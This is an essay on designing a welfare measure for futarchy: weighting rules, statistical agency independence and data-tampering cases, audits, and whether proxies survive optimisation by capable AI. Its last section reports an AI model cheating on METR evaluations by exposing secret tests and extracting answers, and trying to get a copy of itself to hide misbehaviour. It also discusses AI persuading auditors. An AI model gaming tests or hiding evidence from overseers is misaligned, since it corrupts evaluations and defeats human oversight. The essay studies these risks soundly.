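Multiplying measures together may look like a safeguard, since a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, relies on this in a proposed welfare measure for economies that are automating. The author is an independent researcher who has tested the formula only in simulation. The score is A × W × E:

- A, for agency, depends on whether people have work, whether their pay reaches a living wage, and how much of the time that automation frees comes back to them.
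- W, for wellbeing, depends on time for family and rest.
- E, for economic stability, depends on output per person, inequality and employment.

The formula has three variables that industry and government can change. Industry controls the number of hours it automates in each worker's week. Government influences redistribution, which means the share of freed hours that go to family and rest in the formula, but spending on retraining and income support in the policy discussion. Industry and government both affect the ​share of the workforce that can find a job.

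Kandasamy simulated a government, an industry and a population that learned by trial and error, with the score as their only reward. In a version based on the United States, the formula's solution was to automate nothing, which scored 0.895. But the learning agents tended to automate 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week and scored about 1.4 to 1.7. Wellbeing more than doubled, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75.

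The paper describes this as an outcome with high automation and low redistribution, where people have more free time but too little money to enjoy it. It concludes that the law should separately enforce a minimum level of redistribution, regardless of the score.

There is a good case for a separate floor. According to the paper, multiplying the components prevents one from compensating for another, but this is true only when a component is zero. If agency is 0.7, wellbeing is 2.2 and stability is 1, the product is 1.54, which is higher than if all three were 1. A floor of 0.9 on agency would rule out this outcome.

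But redistribution may be the wrong place for the floor. Under the paper's formula, wellbeing can reach 2 only if at least 37% of the freed hours go to family and rest, compared with 10% in its American baseline. So the agents probably redistributed far more than the paper's description suggests.

The formula's own solutions also leave pay below the living wage. In a version based on Canada, the solution is to automate 20 hours a week, which by the formula's own equations puts pay about 15% below the living wage. With full redistribution, the solution is 29 hours, and pay is about 30% below. Income support might make up the difference, but the formula doesn't count it. A floor on household income would protect people more directly.

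### Choosing the weights

Every rule except the plain minimum needs weights or something equivalent. Equal weights are easy to explain, but the United Nations group calls them essentially arbitrary, since nothing justifies treating a unit of health as worth a unit of education. Weights can also come from patterns in the data. One common statistical method gives the most weight to measures that rise and fall together, so if nine out of ten measures follow income, the tenth will count for little, however much people care about it.

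Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* lists several political methods. Two of them, national market value and Merkle's yearly reports, avoid weighing separate measures. The most conservative is the elected legislature from his original proposal. Hanson likes this because governments already decide most things this way, and a proposal is easier to judge if it doesn't change everything at once. Voters could also see which representatives had voted for which weights. But representatives would trade favours, for example by supporting a higher weight for rural income in return for votes on something else.

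Another method is to fit the function to citizens' choices. A computer picks two random packages of outcomes and asks a random citizen which she prefers. After many questions, it finds the function that best predicts the answers. Suppose one package offers a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $40,000, and the other offers 80 and $44,000. If citizens split evenly, the function will treat two more years of life expectancy as worth about 10% more income. To ask fewer questions, the computer can focus on the comparisons that would improve the function most.

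This would be hard to corrupt with bribes, since nobody knows in advance who will have to choose. But as with Ann and Ben's library and road, choices don't show how strongly people feel, so a slight preference among 51% of citizens would outweigh a strong one among 49%. Many people would also struggle to say how much a small change in an inequality index matters to them.

In a variant that Hanson credits to Peter McCluskey, private groups propose complete functions. A jury or the legislature later decides a random sample of test cases, and the official function is the one that traders expect to disagree with the fewest of those decisions. This lets experts work out the details while ordinary people or their representatives judge the results. The choice of function depends on who picks the range of test cases, because a function can do well on everyday choices and badly on rare disasters.

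In Hanson's most demanding method, every citizen submits her own function scoring each outcome from 0 to 1, and the government adds the functions together. He expects organisations to offer ready-made functions, so most people would have little to do. He would charge citizens extra if their functions took a lot of computation.

The limit of 1 stops anyone from claiming unlimited influence, but citizens could still gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose every policy under discussion would leave life expectancy between 80 and 82. If Ann's function rises steadily from 0 at age 40 to 1 at age 100, the difference between 80 and 82 changes her score by about 0.03. If it rises from 0 at 80 to 1 at 82, the same difference changes her score by 1, which gives her 30 times as much influence. But her function is then flat below 80, so a life expectancy of 50 gets the same score as one of 79. If most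 citizens did this, the combined function would barely distinguish a catastrophe from a small decline.

In Hanson's polls on these methods, fitting a function to random choices came third. A legislature could combine the methods by drafting the weights from citizens' choices and then voting on the result. It would at least have to explain any large departure from those choices.

### Separate jobs for separate measures

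A designer can avoid choosing some weights by keeping some measures separate. In *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, Barrington-Leigh (2021) criticises indices that mix human experience with ecological limits. His example is an index of progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals that adds up 100 numbers with equal weight. In such an index, better schools can offset a collapsing fishery.

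He proposes that governments maximise life satisfaction within physical limits. Independent agencies would set a separate limit for each resource or kind of waste, such as water extraction or carbon emissions. A limit might at first only stop emissions from growing, then tighten as scientists learned more. The limits would be meant to slow changes whose long-term effects nobody can predict, without anyone having to convert those effects into points of satisfaction.

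Within the limits, Barrington-Leigh, like Burger and colleagues, would weight other indicators by how much they affect life satisfaction. Suppose losing a job lowers satisfaction by 1 point and living on a noisy street lowers it by 0.1. The index would then give ten people living on noisy streets the same weight as one person losing a job. Researchers would keep such estimates in a public database and revise them as evidence improved.

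Objective measures like these are usually cheaper to collect than large surveys. They would also make the score harder to fake, because a union couldn't change this year's index by lying about its members' happiness. Persistent lying could still distort the estimates over time.

One objection is that ecological damage matters largely because it will eventually harm people, so separating it from welfare is artificial. Barrington-Leigh accepts that the difference is partly one of degree, and adds that a government could replace a limit with an ordinary welfare calculation once the effects became predictable.

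Another objection is that a needless limit might do more harm than the damage it prevents. He replies that non-material changes matter far more for life satisfaction. In projections he cites, growth in income and healthy life expectancy would raise the world average by less than 1 point by 2050, while plausible changes in a few non-material variables make a difference of nearly 3.5 points. But these are world averages based on past trends, and a strict limit on fertiliser could still be disastrous for a poor country.

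He deliberately leaves open how strict the limits should be. That is a serious gap for a governance utility function, because an industry that can't change the score will try to change the limits. Decision markets could estimate how much life satisfaction would change if each limit were looser. The agency could depart from the estimate but would have to defend its decision in public.

### Dashboards

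The United Nations group's main proposal keeps the measures separate, in a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and the planet, 14 cover people's present well-being, six cover equality and inclusion, and six cover the resources needed for future well-being. The indicators include deaths in conflict, life satisfaction, loneliness and the richest 1%'s share of wealth. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect that data.

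The group acknowledges that a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall if one indicator improves and another gets worse. It recommends also developing a few headline numbers, but its members couldn't agree on one. They considered the index that penalises shortfalls, and reported that nobody has yet worked out suitable weights for many of its components.

A government that ran decision markets on the whole dashboard would get 31 pairs of prices for each policy. If 19 indicators were likely to improve and 12 to get worse, officials could pick the figures that suited them, as Burger and colleagues warn. Requiring all 31 indicators to improve would block nearly every policy. Averaging them would count health at least three times, through healthy life expectancy, low-birthweight babies and years of life lost to early death, but life satisfaction only once.

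A dashboard is more useful for setting floors and noticing neglect. If a policy raised the score while loneliness and child poverty also rose, the government should find out why. But the warning might come late, because several of the indicators take two to four years to appear.

### The case against a single function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that no AI system or rigid bureaucracy should make high-stakes decisions using a single objective that it treats as certain. He relies on theorems showing that several plausible principles cannot all be satisfied together. One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations of different sizes.

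Suppose a million people have excellent lives, with a welfare of 100 each. Now consider these changes:

1. Everyone's welfare rises to 101, and 200 million people come into existence with a welfare of 1. Lives at 1 are barely worth living, but they are worth living. Since everybody gains and nobody loses, this seems no worse.
2. Everyone has a welfare of 2 instead. The population is the same size, with no inequality and more welfare in total, so this also seems no worse.
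3. Everyone's welfare rises to 3, which is clearly better.

These steps imply that 201 million lives barely worth living are better than a million excellent ones, which is a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. But many of us would say that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. Any function that ranks every population must conflict with this judgement or with one of the steps.

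More complicated formulas have the same problem. Eckersley considers a softened minimum, which gives priority to whichever goal is doing worst but still responds a little to the others. It still needs an exchange rate between goals and violates one of the principles. He also rejects simply choosing a principle to give up. Philosophers and voters disagree so much about which one to drop that he thinks it would be irresponsible to build a choice into a powerful system.

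He would build uncertainty into the function. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign a 70% chance to one outcome being better than another. If the most promising option was not clearly better than the others, the system would ask a human.

Eckersley proves that uncertainty has limits too. When four principles conflict, as in the argument above, any complete ranking breaks at least one of them. The chances of breaking each principle must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one principle has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. And if the function leaves two outcomes unranked, the system still has to act. Eckersley discusses waiting, choosing at random and looking for a better option, and says none of these is ideal.

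A defender of single functions can reply that a government has to act anyway, and that doing nothing is also a policy. Leaving two options unranked can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a government can't rank a new hospital against a new railway. It might give up its planned hospital for the railway, then give up the railway for a slightly worse hospital, without ever making a choice it considered wrong. The blogger tetraspace grouping summarises a more general argument that agents who don't act as if maximising a single function can do worse than agents who do. A government could avoid the loss in the hospital example by refusing any plan worse than one it had already given up.

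Eckersley argues that the tensions in the theorem also appear in smaller decisions, even though no parliament will vote on multiplying the population by 200. A long series of these decisions, he says, can lead somewhere nobody would have chosen. This is a good reason to be careful with housing and family policy, which change how many people exist, but a weaker reason to reject a single function for deciding between two ways of treating the same patients. For other conflicts, such as freedom against fairness, he mostly conjectures that similar theorems exist.

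A legislature could take his advice by adopting several functions with different weights. A policy that did better on all of them would become law automatically. The legislature would vote on any other policy, so people who answer to voters would still decide the disputed cases.

Requiring every function to approve a policy would protect against faking only if the functions relied on different measures. Suppose three functions combine life satisfaction, income and health, and each gives half its weight to a different measure and a quarter to each of the others. The attacker in the illustration could still raise all three scores by at least 25 points, because they all count life satisfaction. If one function left out life satisfaction and weighted income and health equally, she could raise its score by at most 12.5 points. Sabotage would become easier, though, because she could deny a policy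 automatic approval by lowering its score on just one function.

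## Who should take the measurements, and who may change the function?

Whichever rule combines the measures, a proxy is only as secure as the body that reports it. Argentina's government corrupted its price index after replacing a single official. Leaders in the United States and at the World Bank have since pressured the people who produce official figures, with different results.

### The dismissal of the American labour commissioner

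On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its May and June figures by a combined 258,000, the largest two-month cut since the early COVID-19 crisis according to Wealth Professional's *Trump says the jobs data was “rigged”*. Hours later President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He called the report "rigged" but gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*). The BLS routinely revises its monthly figures as more employers reply, so a large revision doesn't by itself indicate tampering. Economists who had served under both parties defended her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025).

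Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that there has been no evidence of manipulation. Hours before the vote, the BLS published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

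The agency stayed honest but got weaker. At the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior positions were vacant. It had shrunk the sample of prices it uses to calculate inflation and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During a 43-day government shutdown it couldn't collect the data for October's unemployment rate, so for the first time in its history it didn't publish one. Mutikani traces part of the problem to years of low funding under both parties. A government can therefore weaken a measure without falsifying anything. For example, halving a random sample raises the sampling error by about 41%. A welfare function also needs a rule for missing figures, or nobody will know how to settle the bets that depend on them.

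Fear could do more damage than a general bias would. Suppose welfare would be 60 with a new tariff and 61 without it. If the agency overstates welfare by 2 points in either case, traders will price the two options at 62 and 63, and the country will still reject the tariff. But if the tariff is the president's favourite policy, statisticians may be afraid to report that it failed. If they add 2 points only when the tariff passes, it wins by 62 to 61. A leader who has already dismissed people for reporting bad news can bias a decision this way without making the credible secret promise that Hanson thinks would be necessary.

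### How staff altered the Doing Business index

Doing Business was an annual World Bank index that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. China came 78th in the 2017 edition. In October 2017 the draft of the next edition ranked it 85th, because similar countries had improved more. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking, and the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time.

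Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, then asked the team to work out China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, according to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board. China would have ranked 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons. The team then considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two, but the same change would have helped other countries too.

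Finally, a few team leaders looked for entries that were open to reasonable dispute, and changed three of them. One was the credit China received for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and because no other country had a law like it, the change wouldn't affect any other country's score. China's score rose by nearly a point, which put the country back at 78th.

The investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. In a statement quoted in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*, Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

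The investigators also found that staff raised Saudi Arabia's score in the 2020 edition so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. Staff said they had feared for their jobs, and some on short contracts feared losing the right to stay in the United States. The Bank also sold governments advice on improving the conditions the index measured, so it had a financial interest in showing that the advice worked.

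Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, publicly questioned the index in January 2018 and resigned 12 days later. According to the Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF, explained*, the issue then went away until a whistleblower on the team came forward in 2020. The World Bank ended the index in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

Ranking countries made the tampering more effective, since changing three entries moved China's score by less than a point but its rank by seven places. A welfare function should use the scores themselves. Senior managers also saw the draft result while there was still time to change it. Machen and colleagues suggest keeping the rankings within the team until they are final.

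### Independence by law

Hanson points out that most rich countries have kept corruption in their long-term GDP figures to tolerable levels, even though a great deal depends on them. But much more would depend on a futarchy's welfare figures, so they would need stronger protections.

The law could give the head of a statistical agency a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct proved in court. It should also protect the agency's staff and budget. The Trump administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fears that statisticians will be among them. But strong protection may leave a country stuck for years with a head who is honest but incompetent.

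Written rules about methods also help. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method, and that the BLS would announce it in advance and publish the supporting research. The World Bank team customarily announced a new method in one edition and applied it in the next, but a director introduced a change weeks before the 2020 edition came out. Staff told the investigators that this was against Bank policy, but none could produce a written rule. A strict rule would sometimes force an agency to publish a figure calculated by a method it knows is flawed, but the agency could publish the better figure alongside it.

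### Why a median holds where a mean does not

Hanson's main defence is to have several agencies measure the same thing and take the median. Suppose five agencies measure welfare, and some of them are corrupt:

| | Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 70 | 70 |
| Two report 100 | 69, 70, 71, 100, 100 | 82 | 71 |
| Two report 1,000 | 69, 70, 71, 1,000, 1,000 | 442 | 71 |
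| Three report 100 | 69, 70, 100, 100, 100 | 87.8 | 100 |

Taking the median of five agencies' reports limits how far two corrupt agencies can inflate the result. The median is the third-highest report, so it can't exceed the highest report from the three honest agencies, however much the other two exaggerate. The mean would keep rising as they exaggerated more.

This protection makes the measurement somewhat less accurate. Suppose one large survey would have a typical error of 0.5 points. If five agencies split the same number of interviews equally, each will have a typical error of about 1.1 points, and their median will have an error of about 0.6. The honest reports will also be further apart, so two corrupt agencies could raise the median by about 0.9 points on average, which could still decide a close choice between policies.

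The agencies also need to answer to different people, because if one president can dismiss all five heads, five agencies are little safer than one. The government, the opposition and the courts could each appoint some of the heads, and some agencies could be foreign. Hanson's commissions on city centres would rank cities around the world, so most commissions could be based far from any city with a reason to bribe them. Even then, if an agency loses its reputation whenever its figure differs from the rest, it has a reason to copy the others instead of measuring carefully.

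### Random audits

Machen and colleagues recommend routine audits by people outside the team. Auditors should choose at least some entries at random, because a manager who picks the targets can use audits to get the result he wants. Before anyone raised Saudi Arabia's score, a director sent an employee to re-examine Jordan's reforms. The team looked for ways to help Saudi Arabia only after the employee confirmed that Jordan's data were correct.

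Random audits can catch widespread fraud but are likely to miss a few well-chosen changes. Suppose an index has 10,000 entries and someone alters three. Checking a random 5% of entries has only about a 14% chance of finding any of them, and raising that chance to 90% would require checking more than half the index. Checking every entry that changes after the first complete draft would take much less work, and would have covered all three of the changes to China's data. The auditor would have to ask why each entry changed, because someone who asked only whether the new entry was defensible might have approved the altered ones.

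### Published data and unpredictable indicators

Outsiders can do some of this checking if the agency publishes its data. In an interview reported in Inquirer Business' *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings*, Norman Loayza, who leads the Bank's replacement for Doing Business, promised to publish everything the project collected. But the project's data files contain survey answers that staff have already aggregated and anonymized. Outsiders can recalculate the scores from these files, but they can't check the files against the original answers.

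A lawyer who calls her country's courts corrupt may suffer if the government can identify her, so the agency has good reason to withhold the original answers. It could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each day's file of answers, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Auditors with access to the originals could then detect later changes, but the fingerprint wouldn't help them detect answers that were false when they arrived.

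Another defence is to keep people from knowing which indicators will count. Suppose a region's score is the average of five indicators that everyone knows in advance. Faking 10 points on one of them raises the score by 2. Now suppose the agency lists 50 indicators and draws five in public after the year ends. The same fake has a one in ten chance of counting, so it adds only 0.2 points on average. Scoring all 50 would reduce the gain just as much, but the agency would have to measure ten times as many things. In *Futarchy of Mutating Preferences*, the blogger thequantummilkman suggests a similar shortcut for a function with thousands of parts, averaging a random 100 of them. Traders should offer about the same prices, because the expected score is the same.

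The drawback is that the score will jump around from year to year depending on which indicators are drawn. A late draw also works only for things that leave records, since nobody can go back in December and ask people how lonely they felt in March. The agency could choose the indicators in January and keep them secret, but anyone who knew the list could sell it.

### Who may amend the function?

Even with honest agencies, the function will contain mistakes, and Hanson would have elected representatives correct them. He would not let decision markets approve any proposal that substantially changes how welfare is measured, because traders care only about the reported score. If moving a survey's political questions to the end raised that score, they would approve it as readily as a policy that made people happier. If a treaty required two countries to count each other's welfare, he might split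 the treaty so that markets judged its policies and representatives voted on the new definition of welfare.

Representatives could abuse this power by writing policies into the function. To get a certain road built, they could add a term that was large if someone built the road and zero otherwise, and traders would have to agree that building it raised welfare. Hanson suggests letting courts strike down such terms, or relying on voters to find them scandalous. At worst, he says, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

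Each change to the function also creates a new kind of bet, and Hanson cites this in *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* as a reason to limit how often the function changes. The agencies would have to keep measuring everything in an old version for as long as traders held bets on it, even indicators the legislature had dropped years before.

Frequent amendments would also attract lobbyists. A company that wants a favourable policy has to convince traders that the policy will raise welfare, and may have to convince them again for the next one. But if the company gets a favourable term into the function, it benefits from every later decision.

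If amendments are rare, mistakes last longer. Hanson's remedy is a second market that forecasts welfare as the law will define it a year from now. If that market clearly forecasts harm from a proposal, the proposal fails even if it scores well under today's definition. Suppose the function omits sleep, and a bill to allow longer night shifts scores well. Someone who expects the representatives to add sleep within a year can bet against the bill in the second market. Hanson accepts that this gives more power to representatives who know what changes are coming. A party sure of a majority could also block a bill just by announcing a new definition.

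### When the optimiser can rewrite its own goal

Some optimisers could change the function without a legislature's approval. thequantummilkman imagines an organisation in which a program on a blockchain controls the money and rules. Decision markets choose the organisation's actions, and they can also change its goal, because the goal is part of the program. An outsider could then pay the organisation to adopt one of her aims.

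In one example, the organisation values each 1% rise in a region's GDP at 100 ETH, a digital currency. It can fund either a project that raises GDP by 1% or one that raises GDP by 0.5% and cuts poverty by 1%. A donor offers 75 ETH if the organisation will add poverty to its goal, with enough weight to make it choose the second project. Judged by its old goal, the organisation gives up GDP worth 50 ETH and gains 75 ETH, so it accepts. The donor gains too, because she could have cut poverty by only 0.75% with the same money.

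A government that worked this way would sell terms in its welfare function, at a price based on how much each term would harm welfare as the function already measured it. It would charge nothing for harm to anything the function omitted. If the function didn't count free time, an employer could pay almost nothing to add a term that rewarded longer working hours.

One reader objects that such changes add up. Each one makes the organisation worse at pursuing its original goal, so an organisation that looked ahead would refuse even offers that seemed profitable. This is a good objection if the organisation judges each offer separately. Traders who priced the original goal over the long run would account for later changes, but they would have to predict amendments nobody had proposed yet.

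The danger is much greater if the optimiser can judge a new goal by the new goal itself. To pay traders sooner, Hanson suggests defining welfare partly by next year's official figure. Suppose this year's official welfare is 5% this year's score and 95% next year's official welfare, however that is defined by then. If the score stays at 0.6, official welfare is also 0.6. A proposal to define welfare as 1 from next year onwards would raise this year's figure to 0.98 without helping anyone, so markets would approve it if they could.

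thequantummilkman recommends an elected committee, chosen outside the markets, that can veto proposals. Other suggestions are to limit how many proposals people can make and how complex they can be, and to require a forecast gain of at least 1%. Only the veto would reliably stop the proposal to define welfare as 1, because the proposal is simple and its forecast gain is enormous.

### Should we design a procedure instead?

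Some people think it is a mistake to write down a goal for society at all. Past proposals for what society should maximise, such as saved souls, a workers' paradise or total happiness, suited the people who made them. Whoever writes the goal tends to favour their own interests, perhaps without noticing. On this view, designers should create a fair procedure for choosing and revising goals, and let the population choose them.

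The historical claim is too sweeping, since many people who campaigned against slavery had nothing to gain from ending it. But the worry is reasonable, because landlords writing the welfare function would probably include house prices.

A procedure doesn't remove the problem, because people can write their interests into the procedure too, by deciding who votes, who may propose amendments and how large a majority an amendment needs. It must also rely on people's reports of what they want, and existing institutions have already influenced those wishes.

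Designers also need a standard for judging procedures. Suppose a country must choose between Merkle's annual poll and an elected legislature. Ideally, it would pick the one whose results people would regret least in several decades, but nobody can measure that today. The designers could ask how quickly each procedure would correct a known mistake, or how many choices it would leave open to later generations. These are also proxies, and they can fail if someone optimises for them too hard, as when a country keeps every choice open by never settling anything.

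A country needs both a goal and a decision procedure. Ruan lists a legitimate decision procedure among the things to specify before valuing anything, along with whose lives count and which minimums apply. The country could adopt a provisional function and let later legislatures amend it, while making a few rules, such as the right to vote, very hard to change. Otherwise a majority could use a fair procedure to exclude everyone else from later decisions.

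## Do the proxies hold up when a highly capable AI does the optimising?

A futarchy resembles an AI system with a fixed goal, because in both, people write down what they value and an indifferent optimiser pursues it. *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI*, a LessWrong forum post, asks why people who think this would be very dangerous with an AI often favour futarchy.

### Why trust a market more than an AI?

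Readers of the post gave several reasons. A market has fewer options than an AI that can act freely in the world, it works at human speed, and people can ignore its choices if they are ridiculous. Elected representatives can keep correcting a futarchy's welfare measure, but people may be unable to change a superintelligent AI's goal once it is running.

All of these depend on how people set up the optimiser. A government could let an AI planner choose only from a short list of budgets, treat its choice as advice and amend its goal every year. But a futarchy could lose most of its safeguards if AI systems both wrote the proposals and traded on them.

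If AI systems only trade, people still write the proposals, which limits the options. An AI trader could still tamper with the figures it bets on. If AI systems also write the proposals, they can search millions of possible laws for one that raises the score in a way nobody foresaw.

The law can partly keep decisions at human speed. Hanson's rule that a price gap must last for two weeks applies equally whether people or AI systems are trading. But if AI systems submitted 1,000 100-page bills a week, each member of a 500-member parliament would have to read 200 pages a week for every page to be read once.

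One reader pointed out that if traders expect the cabinet to override the market once it learns more, prices become misleading, as they did with the trick coin. The cabinet could avoid this by deciding before trading starts which proposals it would refuse, but then it couldn't veto a law because of a danger it discovered later.

As long as the markets can't amend the welfare measure, representatives can keep correcting it no matter who does the trading, but they can correct only the failures they notice.

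### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people might stop noticing when proxies fail. He doesn't claim that the worry is new, but his version applies closely to welfare proxies. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano makes the same contrast between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live good lives, and between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

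AI widens the gap between a proxy and the welfare it stands for because it can try far more strategies than people can. For a while people get richer, and they fix each proxy when it fails. Then the system becomes too complex for them to repair by themselves, so they use trial and error to find repairs as well, and those repairs also aim at something easy to measure. The police end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, and legislation creates a convincing appearance of solving problems. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, and a country that slows its use of AI will fall behind economically and militarily.

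Some commenters found this too pessimistic. One argued that people would catch such systems while they were still clumsy. An AI told to reduce crime might lengthen the crime report form, but officials would soon see why reports had fallen. They would have to miss many chances to fix the system before it found a trick nobody noticed. Carl Shulman doubted that partial human control would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that if they could no longer do so, they would soon lose almost all control. Christiano himself thought the median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

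The argument about clumsy early systems is a good one if officials fix the underlying goal each time they catch a trick. If they only penalise the trick, they may be training the system to use tricks they won't catch.

### When the test-taker cheats

Cheating can already make an AI system's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating:

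| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

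This is tampering, in the terms used for welfare measures. A scoring rule changed the result by a factor of at least 24. METR's tasks had known answers and it could read the model's reasoning, but a statistical agency would have neither advantage. If an AI system raised reported welfare by 2 points, there would be no known answer for checking how much of the gain was real.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents that included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

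A statistical agency would face the same uncertainty if it found fewer false records each year. It could test its auditors by planting false records. If the auditors found 60 of 100 planted records and 30 real frauds, the true number of frauds would be about 50, provided the real ones were as easy to find as the planted ones. Frauds by a capable AI might be much harder to find than anything the agency thought of planting.

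The evaluation also shows how hard it is to keep an auditor independent. OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Persuading the people who answer the survey

An AI system could raise a survey measure without tampering with the survey, by persuading the people who answer it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. In most of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points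 more than the debaters did.

Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

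The AI seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

These experiments were about policies, and people may be harder to persuade about how satisfied they are with their own lives. But even a smaller effect could distort a welfare survey. If a conversation raised someone's answer by half a point on the 0 to 10 scale, an AI system would have to talk to 2 million people in a country of 10 million to raise the national average by 0.1 points. It would take about 12,000 full-time canvassers to hold that many 14-minute conversations in the week before the survey, but an AI system could hold them all at once.

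When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An optimiser would therefore do best to persuade people just before the survey, so an agency should interview people on random dates throughout the year. Random dates wouldn't help against an AI assistant that people talked to every day.

Persuasion also weakens the safeguards that were supposed to make futarchy safer than AI. If an AI system can persuade representatives that the welfare measure is working well, they won't correct it. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them.

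### Quantilisation

One remedy is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a design called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example of what she wanted to avoid, an AI told to make money on the stock market that does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which is the probability that people would choose each action. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q (the top tenth if q is 0.1), and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if people chose as usual.

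Suppose officials are equally likely to write any of 1,000 budgets, and the two with the highest scores would be disastrous. An official picks a disastrous budget 0.2% of the time, while a maximiser always does. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring budgets, so its chance of disaster is 2%. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Someone who searched hard for the highest-scoring apple might pick the rotten one.

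Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the method guarantees good results. Suppose the proxy never underrates a budget, and overrates the budgets officials would write by at most k points on average. Expected welfare under the quantiliser is then at least

(average proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

If the proxy scores of ordinary budgets are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and k is 1, the guarantee works out as follows:

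| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (choose as officials do) | 50 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | −23.3 |

Moderate selection gives the best guarantee here. Welfare won't necessarily be terrible when q is 0.01, but the method no longer rules it out.

The guarantee gets weaker if the proxy can underrate budgets. If it can underrate them by up to 2 points, the guarantee for q = 0.2 falls from 59 to 51. If there is no limit on the underrating, only copying the officials guarantees anything. The average error might be small only because some badly underrated budgets offset badly overrated ones, and the quantiliser picks from the top of the ranking, where the overrated ones are. A welfare function that omits friendship will underrate policies that help people make friends, so a designer can't assume that the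 proxy never underrates budgets.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, so an AI that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. The quantilisers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. But they clearly beat simple imitation of human players only on the hopping task, and only when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, even though one of these, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

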